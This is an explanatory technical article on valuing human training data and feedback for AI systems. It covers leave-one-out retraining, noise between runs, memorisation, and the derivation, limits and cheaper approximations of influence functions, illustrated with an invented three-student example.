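# Estimating the marginal value of human training data and feedback to AI systems

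## What is being measured when data is valued

Data valuation is a field of machine learning research that tries to measure how much a particular piece of data improves the model that learns from it. The data may be a web page, a label on a photograph, a patient's medical history, or someone's judgement that one chatbot answer is better than another. AI systems learn from enormous numbers of such items, most of them made by people, and developers want to know which to keep and which to pay for. A related field, data attribution, uses most of the same methods to trace something a model did back to the training examples that led to it.

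In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) give a typical example. A small neural network is trained on the medical histories of a thousand patients, each labeled with whether the patient had heart disease, and then tested on other patients. Ghorbani and Zou ask how much each of the thousand should be paid. They rule out a universal price for a record because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of success, and the other 999 records.

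### How models learn from data and feedback

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer sets these parameters using a collection of examples called the training set. For each example, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Each training step computes the gradients for a small batch of examples and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

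new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × sum of the batch's gradients

Retraining means training again from fresh parameters, usually on a changed training set. The starting parameters and the order of the batches are normally random, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers don't repeat it to measure the effect of a single document. Much of the research on data valuation looks for ways to avoid retraining.

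Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which makes it fluent but awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained. Given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produces George W. Bush's name, followed by text about internet gambling law and then plant breeders' rights. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

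Some qualities of a good answer, such as tone, are hard to write down as a correct output, so developers collect preference comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert describes the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score, higher for the sort of response people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. A comparison affects the language model only through the reward model, so its effect is harder to trace than that of a training document.

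### Utility and marginal contribution

Any claim that data improves a model needs a measure of how good the model is. Researchers express this as a utility function, U, a rule that gives a score to every possible training set. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, write it as

U(S) = Perf(A(S))

where S is a dataset, A is the learning algorithm that turns S into a trained model, and Perf measures that model's performance. The measurement normally uses a validation set, examples that developers hold back from training. Perf might be accuracy, the share of validation examples the model gets right, or for a language model it might be how well the model predicts held-back text.

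The marginal contribution of an item z to a dataset D is then

U(D with z) − U(D)

If training on a dataset D gives 70% accuracy and training on D plus an example z gives 71%, the marginal contribution of z is one percentage point. The contribution can also be zero or negative, and one would expect it to be negative for a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". Most notions of value in this field start from this difference. When D is all the training data except z, the difference is the leave-one-out value. The Shapley value averages the difference over many choices of D.

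The difference is a definite number only once the contribution, the rest of the data, the training procedure and the score are specified.

The contribution being valued can be one record or everything from one source. Ghorbani and Zou valued single patients and also 22 whole British health centres. The value of a group is not in general the sum of its members' values, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn about document scores in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. The result also depends on how the contribution is changed. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on pictures of clothing that was simple enough for them to compute the effect of each change exactly. They ranked the training examples by the effect of removing each one, then by the effect of giving each one extra weight, and the rankings diverged. Both rankings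 were exact, so they diverged because they were based on different effects, not because of approximation error.

Whether a training example helps or hurts a model can depend on the rest of the data. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, added individual examples to many randomly drawn datasets of equal size and found that the same example commonly helped in some and hurt in others.

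Some choices in the training procedure affect the value of data without affecting the finished model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, describe an analyst who fits an ordinary regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. Semivalues, which include the Shapley value, are weighted averages of a record's marginal contributions to datasets, including very small ones. But with fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The analyst has to make up a rule for those cases, such as switching to a different kind of regression or declaring so few records useless. The choice of rule changes the records' values but not the model fitted to all 1,000. On a real credit dataset, Diehl and Wilson varied the size below which a dataset counted as useless, from zero to a tenth of the data. Between the least and the most favourable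 cut-off, the median person's payout under the Shapley value rose by about five times the average payout, and some people's rose by as much as fifteen times the average.

Of the four choices, the score matters most for finding bad data. Li and colleagues deliberately mislabeled a fifth of a set of small photographs and tried to find them with TracIn, a method that estimates each example's effect from gradients collected during training. Of the tenth of the training data ranked most suspect, 54% was mislabeled when they scored the model by its loss on a trusted set of examples, and 83% when they scored it by its raw output for the correct class. Deleting the suspects and retraining raised accuracy by 1.06 points with loss and 3.20 with raw output. The better score depends on the estimator, however. With another estimator, LiSSA, switching from loss to raw output reduced the share of suspects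 that were mislabeled from 65% to 49%.

Li and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a language model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on science questions. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that did not match the question. Scores based on the model's answer were good at finding the wrong answers, but a score based on the explanation text was better at finding the mismatched explanations. With one estimator, the explanation-based score reached 0.596 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, compared with 0.242 for an answer-based score.

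Ghorbani and Zou call this kind of dependence reasonable and desirable, and they have a good case where the value depends on the score. A hospital that wants to predict the age at which heart disease begins should value records differently from one that wants to predict whether it occurs. The cut-off in the credit example is harder to defend this way, because it makes someone's payout depend on how the model would have performed with nine customers, and nobody buying a credit model has a view about that.

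### Three questions about worth

Even with those four things settled, people mean different things when they ask what a contribution is worth. They may want to know how it changed an existing model, how it changes models trained in this way on average, or what they would gain by collecting a contribution that doesn't exist yet.

For a model that already exists, an example's value is specific to the training run that produced the model, including its random starting values and the order of its batches. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes all of this randomness, so the finished model depends only on the data, and there is an exact answer to how it would have come out without a given example. An engineer who wants to know why a deployed system gave a harmful answer needs this information, and arguably so does a contributor who wants credit for a product on the market. Wang and colleagues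 think that most practical interest lies in the specific model that somebody trained and deployed.

The average effect is a property of the training recipe. Suppose that removing a document lowers accuracy by half a point in one run and raises it by a third of a point in the next, with only the random order changed. A developer about to train a new model cannot know which run is coming and has to go by the average. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any such prediction into two parts:

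expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of outcomes between runs

A better method can shrink the first part. The second comes from the randomness of training, and no method that predicts from the data alone can remove it. Averaging the single-run answer over many random starts gives the average effect, but the average effect does not determine the single-run answer. A document with an average effect of zero may still have substantially changed the model that a company shipped. The average is the natural guide for choosing among data already in hand, because the choice has to improve a future training run. It also suits removing data that does harm in run after run.

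Someone buying new data has a harder problem, because they must score candidate data before training on it. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this prospective valuation and distinguishes it from retrospective attribution, which finds the past examples that shaped a prediction. The paper uses one estimator for both, and a model did better on later tests after continued pretraining on data the estimator had selected.

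Matlin and colleagues are more cautious about moving from the past to the future. Text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has the ability, while other text becomes useful only after the groundwork is there. Wang and colleagues saw something like this in GPT-2, a small language model. Early in training, general text contributed a relatively large share whatever the task, and later the text closest to the task took over. What a buyer needs, on Matlin and colleagues' account, is a conditional value,

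Δ_f(a | θ_t, w, B_t)

which stands for the change in a measure f that would follow from a change a in the data, given the model's present parameters θ_t, the mixture of data w and the remaining training budget B_t. A score from last year's run conditions on none of these as they stand today. It can still be a useful clue, and Ran and colleagues' result suggests that it sometimes is, but the way to find out is to train on the new data and look.

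Human labels are also harder to value because nobody knows what the label will be before the person answers. The buyer can only weigh the possible answers by how likely each one is, but even this can be very useful. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an RLHF system that tracks its reward model's uncertainty and selects informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional system that used 200,000. The system also differed in other ways, including updating its models as the labels came in, so the tenfold reduction in labels is not all due to a better choice of comparisons.

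In systems that learn as they go, an early label changes the model, which may lead to different comparisons later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts this influence on later data as part of the early label's effect. Retraining without that label but with every later label left in place would miss it.

Finding bad data, choosing or buying data, and giving credit therefore require different measurements, and a method that does well at one may do badly at another. To pay for data, someone must also decide how to convert a change in accuracy into money.

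### Ana, Ben and Chen

In an invented example used throughout, a company is training a model to answer questions about a university course, and three students have notes to offer. Ana and Ben have identical notes, and Chen's partly overlap with theirs. The company has fixed its training procedure and validation questions, and has trained the model on every combination of the students' notes. Gains are measured in percentage points of accuracy relative to a model trained without any of the notes.

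| Notes in the training set | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Ana | 10 |
| Ben | 10 |
| Chen | 8 |
| Ana and Ben | 10 |
| Ana and Chen | 14 |
| Ben and Chen | 14 |
| Ana, Ben and Chen | 14 |

The company uses all three sets of notes and gains 14 points. How much of that gain is due to Ana's notes, how much to Ben's, and how much to Chen's?

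## Removing one contribution and retraining

The most direct way to find out what Ana's notes contributed is to take them away, train the model again and compare. The difference is the leave-one-out value. For an item z in a training set D,

LOO(z) = U(D) − U(D without z)

With all three sets of notes, the model gains 14 points. Ana's and Ben's notes are identical, so removing either set leaves the gain at 14, and Ana and Ben each have a leave-one-out value of 0. Without Chen's notes the gain falls to 10, so Chen's value is 4.

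This measure is useful because it answers a plain causal question: what would have happened without this one contribution? Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call its simplicity its biggest strength. Laypeople can understand it, and it works with any kind of model that can be retrained. It also fits decisions that developers face. If Chen withdraws and the other two stay, the model loses 4 points, however credit is divided among the three. Most methods that save computation by avoiding retraining are meant to approximate this same quantity.

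### Redundancy

The three values add up to 4, but the company gained 14 points. Nobody gets credit for the other 10, because a leave-one-out value counts only what no one else supplies. Everything in Ana's notes is also in Ben's, so neither gets credit for it.

A value of zero is correct for the case where Ana leaves and Ben stays, but it is a poor guide to what happens when both leave. Suppose the company cleans up its data by deleting every contribution with a value of zero. It deletes both Ana's notes and Ben's, and the gain drops from 14 points to 8, so their notes were worth 6 points together.

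The company could avoid this by deleting one contribution at a time and recalculating. Once it deletes Ben's notes, the value of Ana's rises from 0 to 6 points, so the company keeps them. This protects the model but doesn't produce sensible payments, because Ana and Ben did identical work and only the one whose notes are kept gets credit for the 6 points. Worse, Ana's notes would have been worth 6 points if only she and Chen had taken part, but Ben can reduce that to 0 by submitting a copy of them, even though he gains nothing himself.

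Leave-one-out values can also add up to more than the total gain from the data. Suppose one student supplied exam questions and another supplied the answers, and neither file was useful without the other. The company would lose the whole gain if it removed either file, so each student could claim all of it.

None of this comes from measurement error, because the company knows every number in its table exactly. More careful retraining would still give Ana and Ben zero each.

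### Randomness

A second difficulty in real training is that two runs produce slightly different models even on the same data. If the company trains once with Ana's notes and once without them, the difference between the two models is partly due to chance.

The leave-one-out value therefore comes in two versions, one for a particular model and one for the average over runs. If s is the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the batch order, they are

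effect on this model = U(D, s) − U(D without z, s)

average effect = the mean of that difference over all seeds s

Measuring the effect on this model takes only two runs, as long as the computation is exactly repeatable. But removing an example slightly changes the parameters, which changes every later step, so the second run may end up better or worse for reasons peculiar to that seed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that in many standard training routines, even a slight change in the weight of one example can have erratic effects on the finished model. They have to use smoother versions of these routines to predict the effects.

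Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same run without the example. If the next example moves up to fill the gap, the contents of every later batch change, and the comparison partly measures the effect of that reshuffling. Leaving the gap open avoids this but makes one batch slightly smaller.

### How many runs it takes

Measuring the average effect takes many more than two runs. How many depends on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Let δ be the true average effect and σ the standard deviation of the score when only the seed changes. The company trains n models with the item and n models without it, using fresh seeds throughout. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

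σ √(2/n)

A common standard in experimental work is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To meet it, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Setting δ = 2.8 σ √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

runs in each arm of the experiment.

Suppose the course model's accuracy varies by half a point from run to run. Chen's 4 points are eight times that, so one run with Chen's contribution and one without it are enough to detect the effect. Now suppose the company has thousands of contributors, and one of them raises accuracy by 0.005 points, a hundredth of the run-to-run variation. Detecting that takes 16 × 100² = 160,000 runs with the contribution and another 160,000 without it. At one minute per run, valuing this one person's contribution takes 222 days of computing. Detecting an effect half as large would take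 four times as long.

The company can reduce the number of runs it needs by pairing them, using the same seeds in both arms, because much of the luck may then be common to both and cancel out. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of r, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce 160,000 runs to 16,000. Pairing doesn't change the average being estimated.

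Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether removing a single training image changed the loss on a test image by more than chance would explain. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs and ran the test for every pair of training and test images. With random starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When every run started from the same parameters and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487.

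Fixing the starting point was enough to make most effects visible for the digits, but not for the photographs. Larger networks were noisier, and the figure of 0.025 for the digits rose to 0.786 with a bigger model. Nguyen and colleagues still found some pairs with a clear and repeatable effect in most of their experiments, and they advise trusting attributions only for such pairs. The datasets were also tiny, so one image made up a far larger share of the whole than one document does of a language model's training text.

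Noise from retraining can also exceed the effect of much larger changes to the data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on random subsets of the training data. For an image classifier, the variance between reruns on the same subset was typically 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset, but for two language models the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39.

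### Value as a change in the distribution of outcomes

With enough runs, a developer can estimate the average effect of removing an example very precisely, but the average may not be the right thing to measure. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical case of two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only one time in ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer who will train only once should delete the first, because its effect is dependable, but one who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second, because at least one run will probably get the larger gain.

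Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, build a general definition around this point. They treat training as a random draw: a dataset doesn't determine a model, only a probability distribution over models, and therefore over any measurement of them. Let P(D) be the distribution of some measurement over training runs on D. The distributional influence of an example z is then

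Δ(P(D), P(D without z))

where Δ is any rule for comparing two distributions. If Δ is the difference between the means, this is the average effect again. Δ can also be the change in variance, which shows whether an example makes training more or less repeatable. A third choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single measurement with equal numbers of runs, one can calculate it by sorting the outcomes in each arm, pairing lowest with lowest and so on up, and taking the root mean square of the gaps. It picks up a shift in the average, a change in spread, or both.

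The choice of Δ can change which example ranks as most important. In a small artificial regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues examined how removing training points changed a network's predictions for one input. Removing point 30 moved the average prediction the most. Removing point 31 moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and it was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. Comparing only averages would underrate point 31, even though removing it makes any single model's prediction much harder to anticipate.

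The disagreement also appears on real data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues made 20 removals, each of a different random tenth of a dataset of concrete strengths, and ranked them by how much they changed a prediction's mean and by how much they changed its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on average, and by 11% for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. Rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped more, by 47% and 54%.

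Panda and colleagues reduce the comparison to a single number, μ, which measures how easily someone could tell from the outcomes of training whether an example had been included. It is the gap between two bell curves of equal width, measured in standard deviations. This is the δ/σ of the sample-size formula, so an example with an influence of μ takes about 16/μ² runs per arm to detect. They argue that one number is enough because training consists of many small steps whose combined effect approaches this bell-curve form. Point 31 is hard to describe this way, because removing it mainly changed the width of the curve. Measuring μ directly takes hundreds of retrainings with and without the example, so they estimate it from gradients recorded during one run.

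### Finding the effect of a single removal

With so much noise, the average effect of one example may not be real. Earlier researchers found that estimation methods could not predict the results of leave-one-out retraining, and some took this as a failure of the methods.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on the concrete data. They removed single examples, retrained a small network many times without each one, and compared the results with the predictions of a method that traces an example's effect through the steps of training. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to zero. But the average outcome differed slightly depending on which example was removed, and the correlation between predicted and actual averages approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The two arms used unrelated seeds, so the agreement didn't depend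 on pairing. They write that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy", and the evidence supports this for this network.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar check on a language model and found weaker agreement. They took 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and chose 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small once on all the passages and 50 more times with a different chosen passage left out, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, they used the same starting parameters and batches for every run, without replacing the removed passage in its batch. They measured a passage's effect as the change in the model's loss on a held-out text, averaged over the 50 seeds. For each of 487 held-out texts, they then ranked the 50 passages by measured effect and by the scores of two gradient-based estimators.

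The average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.397 (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) for LoRIF, the paper's own estimator, and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, an older one. The intervals account for the choice of held-out texts but not for the choice of the 50 passages, so LoRIF's small lead is less certain than it looks.

More importantly, both correlations are well above zero. Removing one passage in a thousand therefore has a detectable effect, and a method that never retrains can partly predict it. It is harder to judge how good the estimators are, because averages over 50 seeds still contain noise, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect estimator. Commercial models also train on far more than 1,024 passages. The effect of one passage normally shrinks as the dataset grows, and the number of runs needed to measure it rises with the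 square of σ/δ.

### Rare examples

In some cases the effect of one example is easy to see. The classic evidence comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, who wanted to know why image classifiers learn the labels of odd and even mislabeled photographs by heart. They defined memorisation as a leave-one-out difference:

memorisation of z = P(correct on z, trained with z) − P(correct on z, trained without z)

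where P is the probability over training runs. A typical photograph of a bee scores near 0, because other photographs of bees teach the model to recognise it. A strange one scores near 1 if the model gets it right only when it has seen that very photograph with its label. Replacing "correct on z" with "correct on a test photograph" gives the influence of z on that test photograph.

Feldman and Zhang estimate that measuring this directly for a dataset of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each image compared the models trained on it with those that were not. With 2,000 models, about 1,400 are trained on any given image and 600 are not. Every run therefore provides evidence about every image, and the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset.

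In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended this strongly on only one training image. The two pictures in a pair usually looked very alike. When the increase was above 40 points, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

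To check that these influences were real, they retrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, without the training images from its high-influence pairs. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, a drop that accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

Unlike Ana's notes, these images have no substitute elsewhere in the training set, so removing one has a detectable effect, though it is easy to miss in overall accuracy. Suppose a training image raises the chance of a correct answer on one CIFAR-100 test image by 40 percentage points and does nothing else. The test set has 10,000 images, so overall accuracy rises by 0.004 points, while accuracy in Feldman and Zhang's runs varied by about 0.28 points from seed to seed. By the formula above, detecting the effect would take about 78,000 runs per arm using overall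 accuracy, but only about 25 using accuracy on the one affected test image.

A model has to memorise both unusual but correct examples and outright errors, and Feldman and Zhang's highly memorised images were a mixture of the two. A high memorisation score is therefore not a sign of quality. The images were still useful as a group, since removing the most memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random.

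Training on random subsets also changes the quantity measured, because the example now joins a smaller dataset that may lack its near-copies. For the three students, the nearest equivalent is to add each person's notes to those of one other student picked at random. Ana's notes add nothing to Ben's and 6 points to Chen's, so her value is 3 on average instead of 0. Ben's is also 3, and Chen's is still 4. Using random subsets therefore reduces the redundancy problem as well as making the experiment more practical, but it still requires training thousands of models, which nobody can do for a leading language model.

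## Influence functions: estimating removal without retraining

An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much one observation could change a result, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. The method works out how the trained parameters would shift if the example's weight in the training loss changed very slightly, then scales up that shift to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely.

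### The derivation

Suppose that training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss,

R(θ) = (1/n) × the sum of L(zᵢ, θ) over all examples zᵢ

Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

and its minimum is at slightly different parameters, θ̂ + Δ. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

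When Δ is small, the gradient at the new point is roughly the gradient at the old point plus the curvature times Δ. Let H be the Hessian of R at θ̂, the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on z, and H_z the Hessian of that loss. Then

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε(g_z + H_z Δ) ≈ 0

The first term is zero because θ̂ was the original minimum. Solving for Δ gives

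Δ ≈ −ε (H + ε H_z)⁻¹ g_z

For a very small ε, the term ε H_z hardly matters, and dropping it leaves

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_z

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then shift by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g_z.

The last step converts this shift into a change in something a developer cares about, usually the loss on a query, which can be a validation example or an answer that the model gave. If g_q is the gradient of the query's loss, then

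change in query loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score has to change smoothly with the parameters. Accuracy doesn't, because it jumps whenever an answer flips from wrong to right, so a company that cares about accuracy would normally use validation loss instead.

Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training example, which puts a minus sign in front of the product. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign, so a positive score means that the example helped and that removing it would raise the query's loss. All scores below follow this convention.

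The training gradient g_z gives the strength and direction of the example's remaining push on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example the model already fits and large for one with a high loss, so outliers can dominate the scores. The query gradient g_q shows which parameter changes would affect the query. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts the push into a parameter change, which is small in directions where many other examples constrain the parameters, because the curvature there is high, and large where few do.

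Koh and Liang left H⁻¹ out of the calculation for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help with a 7 in the test set, and every 1 appeared to hurt, only because pixel values are never negative. When they included H⁻¹, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

They also tested the formula on a fault they had planted in the training data. They deleted most of the children who had not returned to hospital from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would return. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. In the model's prediction for one such child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal the fault, because 14 of its 127 input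 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child.

### The mean of five numbers

The whole calculation fits on a few lines for a model with one parameter. Take the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, and let the loss on each number x be (x − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, which is 8. At that point the gradient for 20 is 2 × (8 − 20) = −24, and the curvature is 2 for every number, so H is 2. The predicted shift from removing 20 is

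(1/5) × (1/2) × (−24) = −2.4

The mean of the other four numbers is 5, so the real shift is −3.

The gap comes from the term ε H_z, which the derivation dropped. Removing 20 removes both its gradient and its share of the curvature. The influence function still uses the curvature from all five numbers, which is too large when only four remain, so it underestimates how far the mean moves. Subtracting the share from 20 leaves a curvature of 2 − 2/5 = 1.6, and (1/5) × (−24) / 1.6 is exactly −3.

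With a million numbers, this error would be one part in a million. It also affects all five numbers in the same proportion, so they still rank correctly. Neither result is guaranteed for larger models. If only one training example contains a rare fact, that example may supply nearly all the curvature in the directions that encode the fact. The dropped term then cancels most of H in those directions, and the formula can greatly underestimate the effect of removal, no matter how large the dataset is. This is likely to happen with unusual photographs that a classifier has memorised.

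A second error appears when the formula estimates a change in loss. Suppose the query is the number 6. Removing 20 lowers its loss from (6 − 8)² = 4 to (6 − 5)² = 1, a change of −3. The query gradient is 4, so the formula predicts 4 × (−2.4) = −9.6, which would make the squared loss negative. The sign is right, because 20 hurt the prediction of 6, but the size is more than three times too large. The formula extends the slope at 8 in a straight line, while the real loss flattens out as the prediction falls to 6, then rises again.

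Because influence functions use a linear approximation, the estimated influence of a group is the sum of its members' influences. The value of everything one person supplied can therefore be estimated by adding up the influences of the individual items, but these sums become less reliable as the group grows.

### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions, whereas logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets them all, and its influence estimates closely match the results of retraining.

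A network with more parameters than training examples can normally fit the data in many ways, and the random starting point determines which one a run finds. The loss then has no curvature in some directions, so H has no inverse. Developers also stop training early to save compute or avoid overfitting, so the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is not zero, although the derivation requires it to be. The loss may also curve downward in some directions, where the formula divides by a negative number and can make a helpful example look harmful.

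Researchers use two standard repairs. Damping adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature 0.001, H⁻¹ multiplies a push by 1,000, but adding a λ of 0.01 reduces the multiplier to about 91. The other repair replaces H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. With the usual losses, its curvature is never negative.

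These repairs make the formula computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining to five sources:

- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, but the formula describes a shift away from the finished ones.
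- Damping acts as a penalty on moving far from the finished parameters.
- If training stopped early, more training would change the model even with nothing removed, and the formula leaves out this change.
- The formula replaces curves with straight lines.
- Practical methods compute H⁻¹ only approximately.

In the neural networks they tested, the first three accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to another question. They call the quantity being estimated the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and for a removed example z it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

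D(θ, θ̂) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here θ̂ is the finished model, whether or not training has converged, and D measures how much the new model's predictions on the training data differ from the finished model's. The second term raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. In effect, the model unlearns z while changing as little else as possible.

Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network on handwritten digits and tested the effect of removing random training images one at a time. The rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. The correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99. Noise between training runs may partly explain the low correlations with retraining, but the higher correlations with the PBRF show that influence functions approximate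 a well-defined quantity.

The PBRF suits a search for mislabeled examples, where the extra training it leaves out is only a nuisance, but it is a weaker basis for assigning credit. If Chen had never offered any notes, the company would have trained a different model from the beginning, and that model might have learned more from Ana's notes. The PBRF rules out most of that adjustment by holding the other predictions in place.

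Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. This is a problem for anyone who wants to value all of a hospital's records or a publisher's entire archive by adding up scores for individual documents.

### Influence functions as a limit of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reach the same formula by another route, which doesn't need a loss with a single minimum. They begin with unrolled differentiation, which tracks the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. MAGIC performs this kind of calculation for one particular run. Let rₜ be the estimated shift in the parameters at step t if z were missing. For training on the full dataset with a learning rate of η,

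rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) rₜ + (η/n) g_z

with H and g_z computed at the current parameters. The second term is the push that z would have given at this step. The first carries forward the shift built up so far, reduced by the curvature as the rest of the data pulls the parameters back. With random batches, the second term appears only when z is in the batch, but the average is the same.

In the example of the five numbers, suppose the mean has settled at 8 and η is 0.1. Each step multiplies the shift by 0.8 and adds −0.48. Starting from zero, the shift goes to −0.48, then −0.864, then −1.171, and settles at −2.4. It stops changing when Hr = (1/n) g_z, which gives the influence function again.

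The loss for the mean has only one minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the shift also converges when the loss has many minima, as long as the run ends at one of them and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. It converges to the influence function for that minimum, plus a possible component in flat directions, where the Hessian has no curvature. This component depends on the history of the run, and influence functions can't capture it. The proof also needs some technical conditions, such as that the example's gradient must not point along the flat directions, because the shift would then grow without limit.

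In a test of the theorem on the concrete data, the correlation between the two kinds of estimate rose to about 90% as training went on, and it was higher with smaller learning rates. The flat directions had almost no effect on the measured predictions.

The theorem removes the least realistic assumption, that the loss has a single minimum, and helps to explain why influence functions work at all in deep learning. It still assumes that training runs long enough to converge. Developers normally stop training large language models well before that, so the theorem suggests that influence functions may work for these models but doesn't guarantee it.

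### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing it down. For each query, they computed H⁻¹g_q once and then took its dot product with every training gradient. One of their methods, LiSSA, finds H⁻¹g_q by repeating

v_new = g_q + (I − αH) v_old

where α is a small constant. When v stops changing, αv equals H⁻¹g_q. Each repetition needs only the product of H and a vector, which a computer can estimate from a small batch of data. But a repetition costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of them for every query.

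Influence functions also require the gradient of every training example. Computing these gradients takes about as much work as one pass of training, which can cost more than a million dollars for a large language model. The methods below reduce the work of one or both computations, but each loses some accuracy or generality.

**Ignoring curvature.** The approach that takes the least compute replaces H with the identity matrix and scores an example by g_q · g_z, the similarity of two gradients. The justification is that a single training step on z with learning rate η lowers the query's loss by about η g_q · g_z. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up these changes over training. In practice it uses the gradients at a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints.

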